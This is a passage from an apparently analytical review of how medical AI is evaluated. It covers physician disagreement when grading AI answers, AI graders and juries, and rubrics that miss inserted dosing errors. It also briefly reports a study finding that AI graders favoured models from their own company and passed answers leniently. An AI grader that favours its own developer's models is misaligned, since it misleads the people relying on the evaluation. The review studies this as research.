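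In a further experiment, the models also received the physician's explanation of what each new finding meant, and their ratings improved. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models had the medical knowledge but struggled to update their beliefs. That interpretation is doubtful because some explanations nearly gave the answer away, such as one that called pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) the least likely diagnosis. Seven of the eight models also named the correct diagnosis more often when the evidence came step by step than when they received it all at once. If updating were their main weakness, they would more likely have done worse with step-by-step evidence, although the prompts for the two tasks also differed.

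### Poor reasoning or a different use of the scale?

A low score can mean that a model misread the evidence, or that it read the evidence correctly and chose a more extreme rating than the panel did. On the question about switching drugs, a model that answers +2 loses seven-eighths of the credit even though it agrees with the majority about the direction. Aggregate scoring tends to penalise anyone who often uses the extreme ratings, and McCoy and colleagues found that the models did so. Part of the gap between models and physicians may therefore come from the scoring.

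The labels that Fournier and colleagues suggest for diagnosis make this worse. They run from "very unlikely" through "more likely" to "very likely", which mixes the size of the change with the final probability. Suppose the confused man on warfarin probably has a bleed around his brain, and the doctor then learns that he has vomited. A candidate who rates the change might answer +1, and one who rates the resulting probability might answer +2, even though both reasoned the same way. Panellists and candidates who trained in the same hospitals may share an understanding of the scale that a model lacks. The labels in ER-Reason, from "much less likely" to "much more likely", avoid this ambiguity because they describe only the change.

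Even so, overconfidence is more than a matter of style. In the version of the scale described by Lubarsky and colleagues, +2 means "certain or almost certain", and a doctor who is that sure may stop looking for other causes. Treating an irrelevant finding as important is also an error, whatever scale the test uses.

Developers could separate these explanations by rescoring the models' answers on a three-point scale. If a model's deficit against physicians disappeared, it would have come mainly from the strength of its answers. If the deficit remained, the model would be misjudging the direction or reacting to irrelevant findings. Developers could also examine the reasons behind the answers. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) asked 209 medical students to explain each answer in writing, then checked whether those who earned credit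 had reasoned correctly and those who earned none had not.

Models also vary widely in how they use the scale. In ER-Reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking gave more than twice as many non-zero answers as GPT-5.2 Thinking, yet their weighted kappas differed by only about 0.02. Models with similar scores can therefore behave very differently, with one revising its diagnosis at almost every finding and another often leaving it unchanged.

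### AI models as the expert panel

Recruiting 15 physicians is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried AI models instead. Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, had ChatGPT-4o write a 32-question test on heart and lung disease, which 25 second-year medical students in Montreal took for practice. To create the scoring key, they used three AI systems (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot), each once with the students' course material and once without it, for a total of six "experts".

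Hudon and colleagues report that the students averaged 22.8 out of 32, with an alpha of 0.76. These figures may be unreliable, because the average scores they list for the individual questions add up to 24.4. Some questions also departed from the format by presenting no new finding. Every student earned full marks on four questions, including one about whether a patient's history is useful.

The students' answers correlated more strongly with those of models given the course material (0.64) than with those of the other models (0.41). Hudon and colleagues conclude that models with the course material can reliably simulate expert reasoning. But the students had studied the same material, so the stronger correlation may show only that both had learned the same course. No physician panel answered the questions, so it is unknown whether physicians would have produced a similar key.

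Replacing the panel's physicians with AI models removes the expert judgment that makes the votes meaningful. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, notes that scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. An 8 to 4 split among physicians at least shows how practising doctors differ. A split among six AI answers may come from the prompts, the course notes or chance, and two answers from the same system are not independent opinions. If the models share the tendency to give strong answers that McCoy and colleagues found, the answer key will reflect it. A model trained against that key would score higher for copying the tendency, with no physicians' votes to counter it.

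## How far do physicians agree when they grade AI answers?

The largest public set of physicians' grades for AI answers comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by language models, and each ends with a message for the tested model to answer. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

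Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer gains seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

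Suppose the family of the 81-year-old man asks what to do about his new confusion. A hypothetical rubric might give 10 points for sending him to hospital at once, 5 for asking about anticoagulants and 5 for mentioning a head scan, and subtract 10 for advising the family to wait overnight. An answer that sends him to hospital at once and mentions the scan scores 15/20, or 75%. An answer that asks about anticoagulants and mentions the scan but tells the family to wait overnight scores zero.

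An AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grades the models that developers test on HealthBench, rather than physicians. To check the grader, OpenAI collected repeated physician grades on 34 "consensus" criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which apply to many conversations. Most of the benchmark's criteria apply to only one conversation each. In the 3,474 conversations that Agnoli and colleagues graded, consensus criteria made up only about 15% of all criteria, so the repeated grades provide little direct evidence about the other 85%.

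### Agreement on the consensus criteria

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 of these judgements, which came from 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 items, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94.1% of the items had exactly two graders. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items.

Two physicians agree about 78% of the time. But because they marked 77% of the criteria as met, they would agree on 64.6% of them by chance alone, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.38. *MAM-AI* (2026), which checks several AI graders against HealthBench's physicians, warns that overall agreement is misleading for this reason.

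OpenAI reports agreement as macro-F1, which also guards against this problem. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of items that both graders marked as met, divided by the sum of the two graders' "met" totals. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". A grader who always writes "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of about 0.44.

GPT-4.1's grades had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' grades. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 graded items and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. On these criteria, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but that is a modest standard because the kappa between physicians is about 0.38.

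### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas used generalizability theory to divide the variation in the grades. Differences between physicians in how readily they marked criteria as met accounted for 2.4%. Differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet, accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual variation.

The physicians' share is far below the 15.9% that Homer found for examiners in PLAB2. A yes-or-no question about a stated criterion probably leaves less room for general harshness than a score out of four does. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Retraining or excluding a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would therefore reduce disagreement very little.

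They interpret the large residual as disagreement specific to each case and liken it to case specificity in clinical examinations. This overstates the disagreement, because the 81.8% is a share of the variation in grades. Grades also vary when some answers meet a criterion and others do not, which is the variation a benchmark is meant to detect.

Their published figures let us roughly separate the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two physicians grading the same item differ by 1 when they disagree and by 0 when they agree. Their average squared difference is therefore the rate at which pairs disagree, 0.22. For two independent grades of the same item, this average is twice the variance, so the variance between graders of the same item is 0.11. The total variance is 0.1807, so about 61% of it comes from differences between graders of the same item.

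| Source of variation in grades | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Some answers meet a given criterion and others do not | 23.3% |
| Some physicians are more lenient than others | 2.4% |
| Physicians disagree about the same item for other reasons | 58.5% |

The second and fourth rows together make up the residual. Most of it is still disagreement, but more than a quarter is the kind of difference that graders are supposed to find.

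One physician's grade then has a reliability of about 0.39, almost the same as the kappa above, because both measures compare disagreement with what chance would produce. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two physicians' grades would have a reliability of 0.56 and the average of five would have 0.76, while reaching 0.80 would take seven physicians.

These estimates assume that the physicians are interchangeable, that they grade independently and that additional graders would disagree as often as the current ones. They also combine two figures from separate statistical models, which give different weights to items with more than two graders. An error that all the physicians share would not show up in the estimates.

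Grades are less reliable for comparing answers on a single criterion, because differences in difficulty between criteria no longer help to separate the items. Without that 15.8%, the reliability of one grade falls to about 0.28 and that of five to about 0.66. Training often compares several answers that one model gave to the same question. These answers probably differ less than the mixture in HealthBench, which would make a single physician's grade even less reliable.

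### Which answers divide physicians

Physicians disagreed most about middling answers and tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad ones. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" grades as a rough measure of quality. Disagreement was 38.5% where that share was below one half and 1.9% where it was above 94%. The fitted curve for disagreement rises and then falls as the share increases.

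Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when nearly all the grades are "met", physicians can have disagreed only rarely. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recalculated quality without the grades in question. The pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The group below one half also mixes bad answers with borderline ones, so the evidence that physicians agree about bad answers comes mostly from the shape of the curve.

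Physicians' grades may be least consistent on middling answers, which are often the ones developers most need graded. Once a model has stopped making obvious mistakes, further training depends on comparing answers that are all fairly good.

Borgohain and Mariathas could not reliably predict which items would divide physicians, which would have allowed more physicians to be assigned to those items. Predictions based on the number of graders, the length of the answer, and the length and wording of the criterion were only slightly better than guessing. Predictions based on numerical representations of the full text were no better than guessing. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed, and grading within one's own specialty made no detectable difference. That last result is weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the items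 that physician graded.

The wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the variation. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model clarify the five HealthBench criteria on which a panel of AI graders disagreed most. The panel's macro-F1 against the physicians' majority verdict fell by 0.023, a change small enough to be due to chance. This is only indirect evidence about physicians, because they graded the answers only with the original wording.

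Some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would grade the same answer differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread a slide of atypia reached the same diagnosis 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same item twice, so it is unknown how much of the 58.5% comes from such inconsistency and how much from stable differences of opinion.

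### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 items, Borgohain and Mariathas could also use tags that physicians had agreed on in a separate exercise. The tags record whether a conversation involves uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Reference |
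| Medical uncertainty that more information would not resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while true medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that conversations with more of the relevant context could reduce disagreement. On this view, many cases that seem contested are only missing information, as the first description of the 81-year-old man was.

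The result on missing context is fairly convincing. A second set of tags shows the same pattern, with 35.3% disagreement in conversations that lacked enough context and 25.8% in those that had it. But nobody added the missing facts and asked physicians to grade again. Conversations that lack context may also be graded on different criteria, such as whether the answer asks for the right information, and these may be harder to judge. Of HealthBench's seven themes, the one about seeking context had the highest disagreement, at 30.0%. The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of that variation would probably remain even if all the missing context were supplied.

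The result on medical uncertainty is much weaker evidence that physicians agree about contested medicine. One limitation is that only two physicians graded each item. If 80% of physicians would mark a criterion as met and 20% would not, two chosen at random will still agree 68% of the time, so their agreement can't show that an individual item is uncontested. Having only two graders doesn't explain the null result by itself, because real splits across 2,376 items should still have raised the average disagreement.

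The choice of criteria is a better explanation. OpenAI collected repeated grades only for criteria that physicians had already agreed on, which tends to leave out criteria that reflect one side of a dispute. The tags also describe the whole conversation, whereas each grade concerns one criterion. Two physicians who disagree about stopping the man's warfarin could easily agree that an answer acknowledges the limited evidence, but they might disagree sharply over a criterion that required the answer to recommend continuing warfarin. Of HealthBench's seven themes, responding under uncertainty had the lowest disagreement, at 19.2%.

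### Criteria written for a single case

Two later studies had physicians grade answers against case-specific criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine. For each case, two physicians who had not prepared it graded the same AI answer. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians, but kappa was higher at 0.51. These two figures imply that chance agreement was only about 50%, because "met" and "not met" were almost equally common. The physicians were reviewing the criteria for errors in the same session, so they may have read them more carefully than a routine grader would.

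ClinConsensus is much larger, with 2,500 Chinese cases and 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. To test agreement, Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians grade 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, which produced 82,500 matched decisions. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents. The second had 45, all at attending level or above.

Macro-F1 between the two groups averaged 0.77 across the models. Since each group marked a little over half of the criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54. Both groups used checkers, so the figure measures agreement between two grading teams and may be higher than the agreement between two physicians working alone.

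Agreement ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower figures to answers that are broadly plausible but leave important details implicit. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the main warning signs but gave only general advice, and the physician groups differed over whether that satisfied criteria that asked for specific instructions, such as when to seek emergency care. Their macro-F1 for that answer was 0.25, well below what guessing would usually give. For Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case, it was 0.92.

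This kind of disagreement is about how literally to read a criterion, and a clear rule could settle much of it. The ranking of models by agreement is less trustworthy because the number of physicians grading each model varied. The four models with the highest agreement each had 21 to 31 graders in the second group, while the other seven had 4 to 12. With so few graders, one or two unusually strict or lenient physicians could lower a model's agreement.

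Zheng and colleagues then compared three AI graders with each group: GPT-5.1, the small open model Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' grades.

| Grader | Macro-F1 with first group | Macro-F1 with second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| The other group of physicians (average across models) | 0.772 | 0.772 |

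The trained grader agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other. However, Zheng and colleagues split the training and test data by model, not by case. The grader was not trained on answers from the 11 test models, but it may have learned how physicians applied the same criteria to other answers. It could therefore perform worse on new cases.

GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups. Its macro-F1 was still close to the physicians' own, so a grader can have a respectable agreement score even when it marks much more harshly than the others.

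### Psychiatrists grading mental health advice

Agreement can be far worse when physicians rate broad qualities instead of checking criteria. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising, the psychiatrists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

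The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the answer stated the limits of an AI system) to 0.30 for active listening. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the range only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Consistent differences in harshness count as error in these coefficients, and one psychiatrist's ratings averaged 4.19 while another's averaged 3.64. Some of that error would cancel if the same psychiatrist rated all the answers a developer wanted to compare.

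Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference is probably real but is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations produced just as much disagreement as those about suicide.

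In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another cared most about whether the answer would lead someone to seek help, and rated a safe but cold answer lower. The third put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances. This psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so 92% of answers got a 2 for boundaries from this psychiatrist. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

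Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion would not resolve such differences, and that an average score represents nobody's judgement. The interviews support this for boundaries, where two experts held different standards and applied them consistently. They support it less well for the other qualities. One psychiatrist pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer and may imagine different people, which is a problem of missing information. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study can't distinguish firm principles from inconsistency. In the paper's methods section, 5 is the best score on the harm scales, but in the results it is the most harmful. If the psychiatrists were also unsure which way the scales ran, some of their disagreement about harm may come from the rating form.

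A yes-or-no criterion would have removed most of the dispute about boundaries. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether an answer "tells the user that it is an AI and not a professional". They would still disagree about whether it should, and about how many points that deserves. In HealthBench, physicians settle such questions when they write the criteria and assign the points, before anyone grades an answer. High agreement among its graders would therefore show that they can apply the rubric, but not whether they agree with it.

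### Specialists judging management decisions

Management decisions are a useful test of agreement because they often have several defensible answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action on a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). The benchmark has 4,249 actions and 12,747 ratings.

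Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement, which seems to contradict the findings from psychiatry, but they counted three ratings as agreeing if they fell within two points of each other. The figure also covers only actions that the panel considered appropriate or inappropriate, not equivocal ones, where disagreement is most likely. And the benchmark included only cases where every specialist who reviewed the case approved both it and its recommendations. The figure shows that specialists can agree on clear actions in cases chosen for agreement. By contrast, the two emergency physicians in ER-Reason chose exactly the same point on a five-point scale only about half the time.

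Differences within the two-point allowance can also matter. Wu and colleagues treat omitting an action rated 7 as mild harm and omitting one rated 9 as severe harm, which they weight 24 times as heavily. They reduce this problem by counting harm as severe only if all three physicians rate it as severe.

Deciding what an answer recommends is easier than deciding whether the recommendation is wise. When physicians checked which of the listed actions an answer contained, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78. The AI grader that Wu and colleagues built for this task agreed with the same physicians at a kappa of 0.80. Both figures measure agreement on matching text to a list, not whether the ratings attached to the listed actions are correct.

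In smaller studies, specialists often disagreed when they had to make the choice themselves or judge it as a whole. In *CancerGUIDE* (2025), oncologists read long patient notes and chose a treatment by following an American guideline. Two oncologists independently read 11 of the notes and chose the same treatment for seven of them (64%). Eleven patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the oncologists clearly could disagree even when following the same guideline. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians graded AI agents that advise patients. On triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), their grades were within one point of each other only 63% of the time.

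Physicians may also differ over which values a decision involves. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had eight physicians read 50 clinical dilemmas and say whether each possible choice promoted a given value, violated it or had no bearing on it. Pairs of physicians agreed 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought the value was relevant and the other did not. In the other 17%, one thought the choice promoted the value and the other thought the choice violated it.

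## Can an AI grader stand in for a physician?

Developers rely on AI graders for most large-scale testing and training because physicians can't mark enough answers. Whether such a grader can replace a physician depends on its repeatability (whether it gives the same answer the same score every time), its agreement with physicians, and its correctness (whether it scores a dangerous answer below a safe one). Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others, though published evaluations often treat it as if it did. For example, a grader that gave every answer three out of five would be perfectly repeatable but couldn't separate dangerous answers from safe ones. A grader that had picked up a mistaken belief common among physicians would agree with them but score the affected answers incorrectly.

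### Scoring student summaries

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin used the same material to measure how consistently language models repeat their own scores and how closely those scores match experts' (*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, 2026). Four models scored 122 short summaries that medical students had written about six virtual patients. The rubric had two yes-or-no parts (whether the summary was factually accurate and whether it identified the patient) and four parts scored from 0 to 2, such as how far the student had narrowed down the diagnosis. Two experts had already scored every summary and settled their differences by discussion.

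Each model scored the summaries five times with each of four prompts. The basic prompt contained the rubric and the case. The fullest prompt added three scored examples, the reasons for their scores and an instruction to think step by step.

| Grader | Repeatability (intraclass correlation) | Repeatability (kappa) | Exact match with experts, basic prompt | Exact match, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
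| Mistral Large | 0.92–0.98 | 0.66–0.91 | 76% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.92–0.99 | 0.59–0.94 | 58% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B (a small model) | 0.88–0.92 | 0.32–0.52 | 48% | 60% |

With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same scores on every run but matched the experts on only 59% of them, compared with about 39% for random guessing. Averaging repeated runs would not have corrected any scores, because the grader made the same errors each time.

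The intraclass correlations also make the less stable graders look more reliable than they are in a single run, because they describe the average of five runs. A value of 0.92 for five runs implies about 0.70 for one, so a developer who scores each answer only once should expect a reliability of about 0.70.

Agreement varied widely between parts of the rubric, which a single average would hide. On a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, GPT-4o with the basic prompt reached 0.90 for whether the summary identified the patient but only 0.24 for how well the student had turned raw details into medical concepts. The fullest prompt raised the second figure to 0.65. Mistral 7B was the weakest grader overall, yet with the basic prompt it agreed with the experts more than any other model did on the use of medical vocabulary. It did little better than chance on whether the summary identified the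 patient.

The study can't show whether a human examiner would do better than 77%, because Stadler and colleagues do not report how often the two experts agreed before their discussion.

### Juries of AI models

Other studies do make that comparison, usually with a jury, which combines several models' scores for each answer. In *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), three models rated answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the answers, with at least two rating each. The intraclass correlation between the jury and the clinicians' average was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians.

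The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The jury's 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did worse than the clinicians on the 31 clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46) and better only on the 25 answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52). BERTScore automatically measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer and makes no medical judgement, yet it also scored higher than the clinicians overall, at 0.44.

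The comparison also favours the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with an average of clinicians' ratings, which cancels some individual errors, but compared each clinician with only one other. Their coefficients correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.31 for the jury and 0.27 for pairs of clinicians. If two clinicians correlate at 0.27, one clinician should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of two others. That is slightly above the jury's 0.31, but both this difference and the jury's original lead could be due to chance.

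A larger study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), compared an AI jury with a second panel of physicians, using 300 patient records from a public hospital in Johannesburg. For each record, two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and then scored one AI model's answer from 1 to 5 on four scales. A jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the same answers, and a second human panel scored 30 of them.

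| Scale | Correlation with first panel: AI jury | Correlation: second panel | Weighted kappa: AI jury | Weighted kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury's ranking of the answers was closer to the first panel's than the second panel's was. Its advantage over the second panel was much smaller in kappa, probably because kappa also counts differences in severity. On average, the jury marked about one point lower than the first panel. Bassett and colleagues corrected this by mapping the jury's scores onto the panel's scale without changing their order. The correction pushed many scores towards the top of the scale and cut the gap between the best and worst models from 29% to 13%.

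The second panel was a weak benchmark because it had the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning but not the patient's record. Its scores therefore do not show how well two fully informed panels would agree. With only 30 answers, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.66. The jury also lacked the record, so the comparison is reasonable for checking an answer against a known diagnosis. It gives little support for letting a jury judge safety, where kappa was only about a third for both.

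AI graders do better when the question is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models judged whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. The jury's kappa against the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), three senior physicians checked each item, and the AI grader matched their consensus on every judgement of whether a diagnosis was correct.

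A jury of AI graders, which decides by majority vote, can do no better than its best member. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on answers to users who showed signs of psychosis. The jury had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while Gemini alone had 0.75. The jury's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion.

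### Why agreement is a weak test

A grader can agree with physicians as well as they agree with each other and still be poor if the physicians' scores are noisy. If each clinician's score in the MedHELM comparison was the answer's true quality plus independent error, a grader that always gave the true quality would correlate with the average of two clinicians at about 0.65. The jury's correlation was 0.31. This was close to the clinicians' agreement with each other because they were inconsistent, but it was far below the best possible score.

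The result also depends on which physicians count as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement with experts ranging from 66% to 96% across 13 studies. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

Physicians can also agree on a wrong diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues sent 20 cases in which most models had disagreed with the specialists to more senior panels, and they report that the panels sided with the models. In such cases, a grader that follows the specialists' diagnosis will give the better answer a lower mark.

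Finally, agreement on good answers shows little about how a grader would treat bad ones. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), an AI grader and clinicians checked 30 outputs for invented information, and both passed all 30. A grader that passed everything without reading it would have agreed with the clinicians just as often. The healthcare review describes a more informative test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

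### Errors that graders share

Combining graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 30% of dangerous errors independently, their majority vote misses about 22%. If all three miss the same errors, the vote still misses 30%, and their agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Models trained on similar text may well share mistakes. Bassett and colleagues found that AI models from the same company tended to succeed and fail on the same patients. Their study tested diagnosis rather than grading, but a gap in knowledge that leads a model to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to mark the same diagnosis correct when grading another model. The risk is greatest when a developer uses the same underlying model to write and grade the answers.

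Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found signs that AI graders share a leniency. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. AI graders from four companies then judged whether each answer noticed the gap or asked about it, as a good answer should. On a sample of 50 answers, the graders passed 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%. The graders also agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.65 across all the answers) than with a human consensus on the sample (0.20 to 0.43).

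The size of that gap is uncertain because Afrasyab, a physician, was one of the three people who formed the consensus, and because 14 of the 33 distinct shortened messages could still be answered safely. But the graders looked more lenient when the analysis included only clinical questions with important information missing.

Graders in this study also tended to favour models from their own company, even after Afrasyab adjusted for each grader's general leniency. The advantage was about ten percentage points for GPT-5.5, enough to change which model looked safest. Bassett and colleagues looked for the same preference in their jury and found none. Whether graders were too lenient or too strict also varied between studies. Afrasyab's graders were lenient, whereas the Johannesburg jury and GPT-5.1 in ClinConsensus were strict.

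### One error in an otherwise unchanged answer

Testing correctness requires answers whose errors are known in advance. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) created them by inserting a single clinical error into an answer from OpenAI's o3 model. They used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care.

Two language models first identified which types of error could fit an answer. A third inserted the error and changed as little else as possible. A program checked how much the text had changed, and another model checked that the error was present, could affect care and read naturally. An AI grader then scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's rubric.

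To find out whether the errors mattered, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 pairs to 12 reviewers. Five were doctors, and the rest were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers judged each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They were unanimous about wrong doses and wrong thresholds (nine pairs of each). They often disagreed about invented citations, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and excessive urgency, which may leave the treatment unchanged.

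Farrow and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two answers:

discrimination = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + half the share of ties

A perfect method scores 1, and one that can't tell the answers apart scores 0.5.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
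| LiveMedBench (cases from online consultations) | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' own queries) | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench Professional did worst, with only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 on HealthBench.

These averages depend on the choice of errors. Invented evidence made up nearly a quarter of the HealthBench pairs, and reviewers disagreed about whether it mattered. But leaving out the four disputed error types raises HealthBench's discrimination only to about 0.62. The original answers may also contain mistakes, but these matter less than they might seem to because the altered answers contain the same ones.

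Much of this failure comes from the rubric rather than the AI grader, because a physician who marked only the listed criteria would also have given many of the pairs equal scores. Farrow and colleagues did not have physicians grade the pairs, and their reviewers saw the altered passage highlighted, so the study does not show how many errors a physician would have caught. But a physician who noticed a dangerous dose could at least report it, even if the rubric had no criterion for it.

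### Why wrong doses and thresholds escape

Suppose an answer recommends taking the confused 81-year-old to hospital and mentions a head scan, but also says he can later restart warfarin at 50 mg a day instead of his usual 5 mg. The hypothetical rubric for his family's question has no criterion for the dose, so the answer scores 75% with or without the tenfold error.

A rubric writer can foresee that urgency will matter for a confused man with a head injury, but it is much harder to foresee every incorrect number a model might add. Farrow and colleagues had three language models label which of HealthBench's case-specific criteria addressed each inserted error.

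| Inserted error | Discrimination on HealthBench | Questions with no relevant case-specific criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 0.761 | 47% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 0.593 | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 0.541 | 72% |
| Wrong threshold | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 0.516 | 95% |

Even with a relevant criterion, the grader often failed to favour the original answer over the altered one. It favoured the original only about 28 percentage points more often than the reverse when the altered answer had a wrong threshold, and 23 points more often when it had a wrong dose. One likely reason is that a criterion can mention a drug without stating the correct dose, so the grader has to know it already.

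Adding criteria to a rubric helps when they state the facts to check, but length alone does not solve the problem. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better discrimination, because unrelated criteria broke ties in favour of either answer. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from very detailed rubrics. Discrimination on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

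### Stronger graders, warnings and search

A stronger grader recovers some of the missed errors. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with three models. Discrimination was 0.608 for GPT-4.1 (the benchmark's usual grader), 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of the three reached 0.638, below Gemini alone. On errors involving a wrong threshold, all three graders scored between 0.53 and 0.55.

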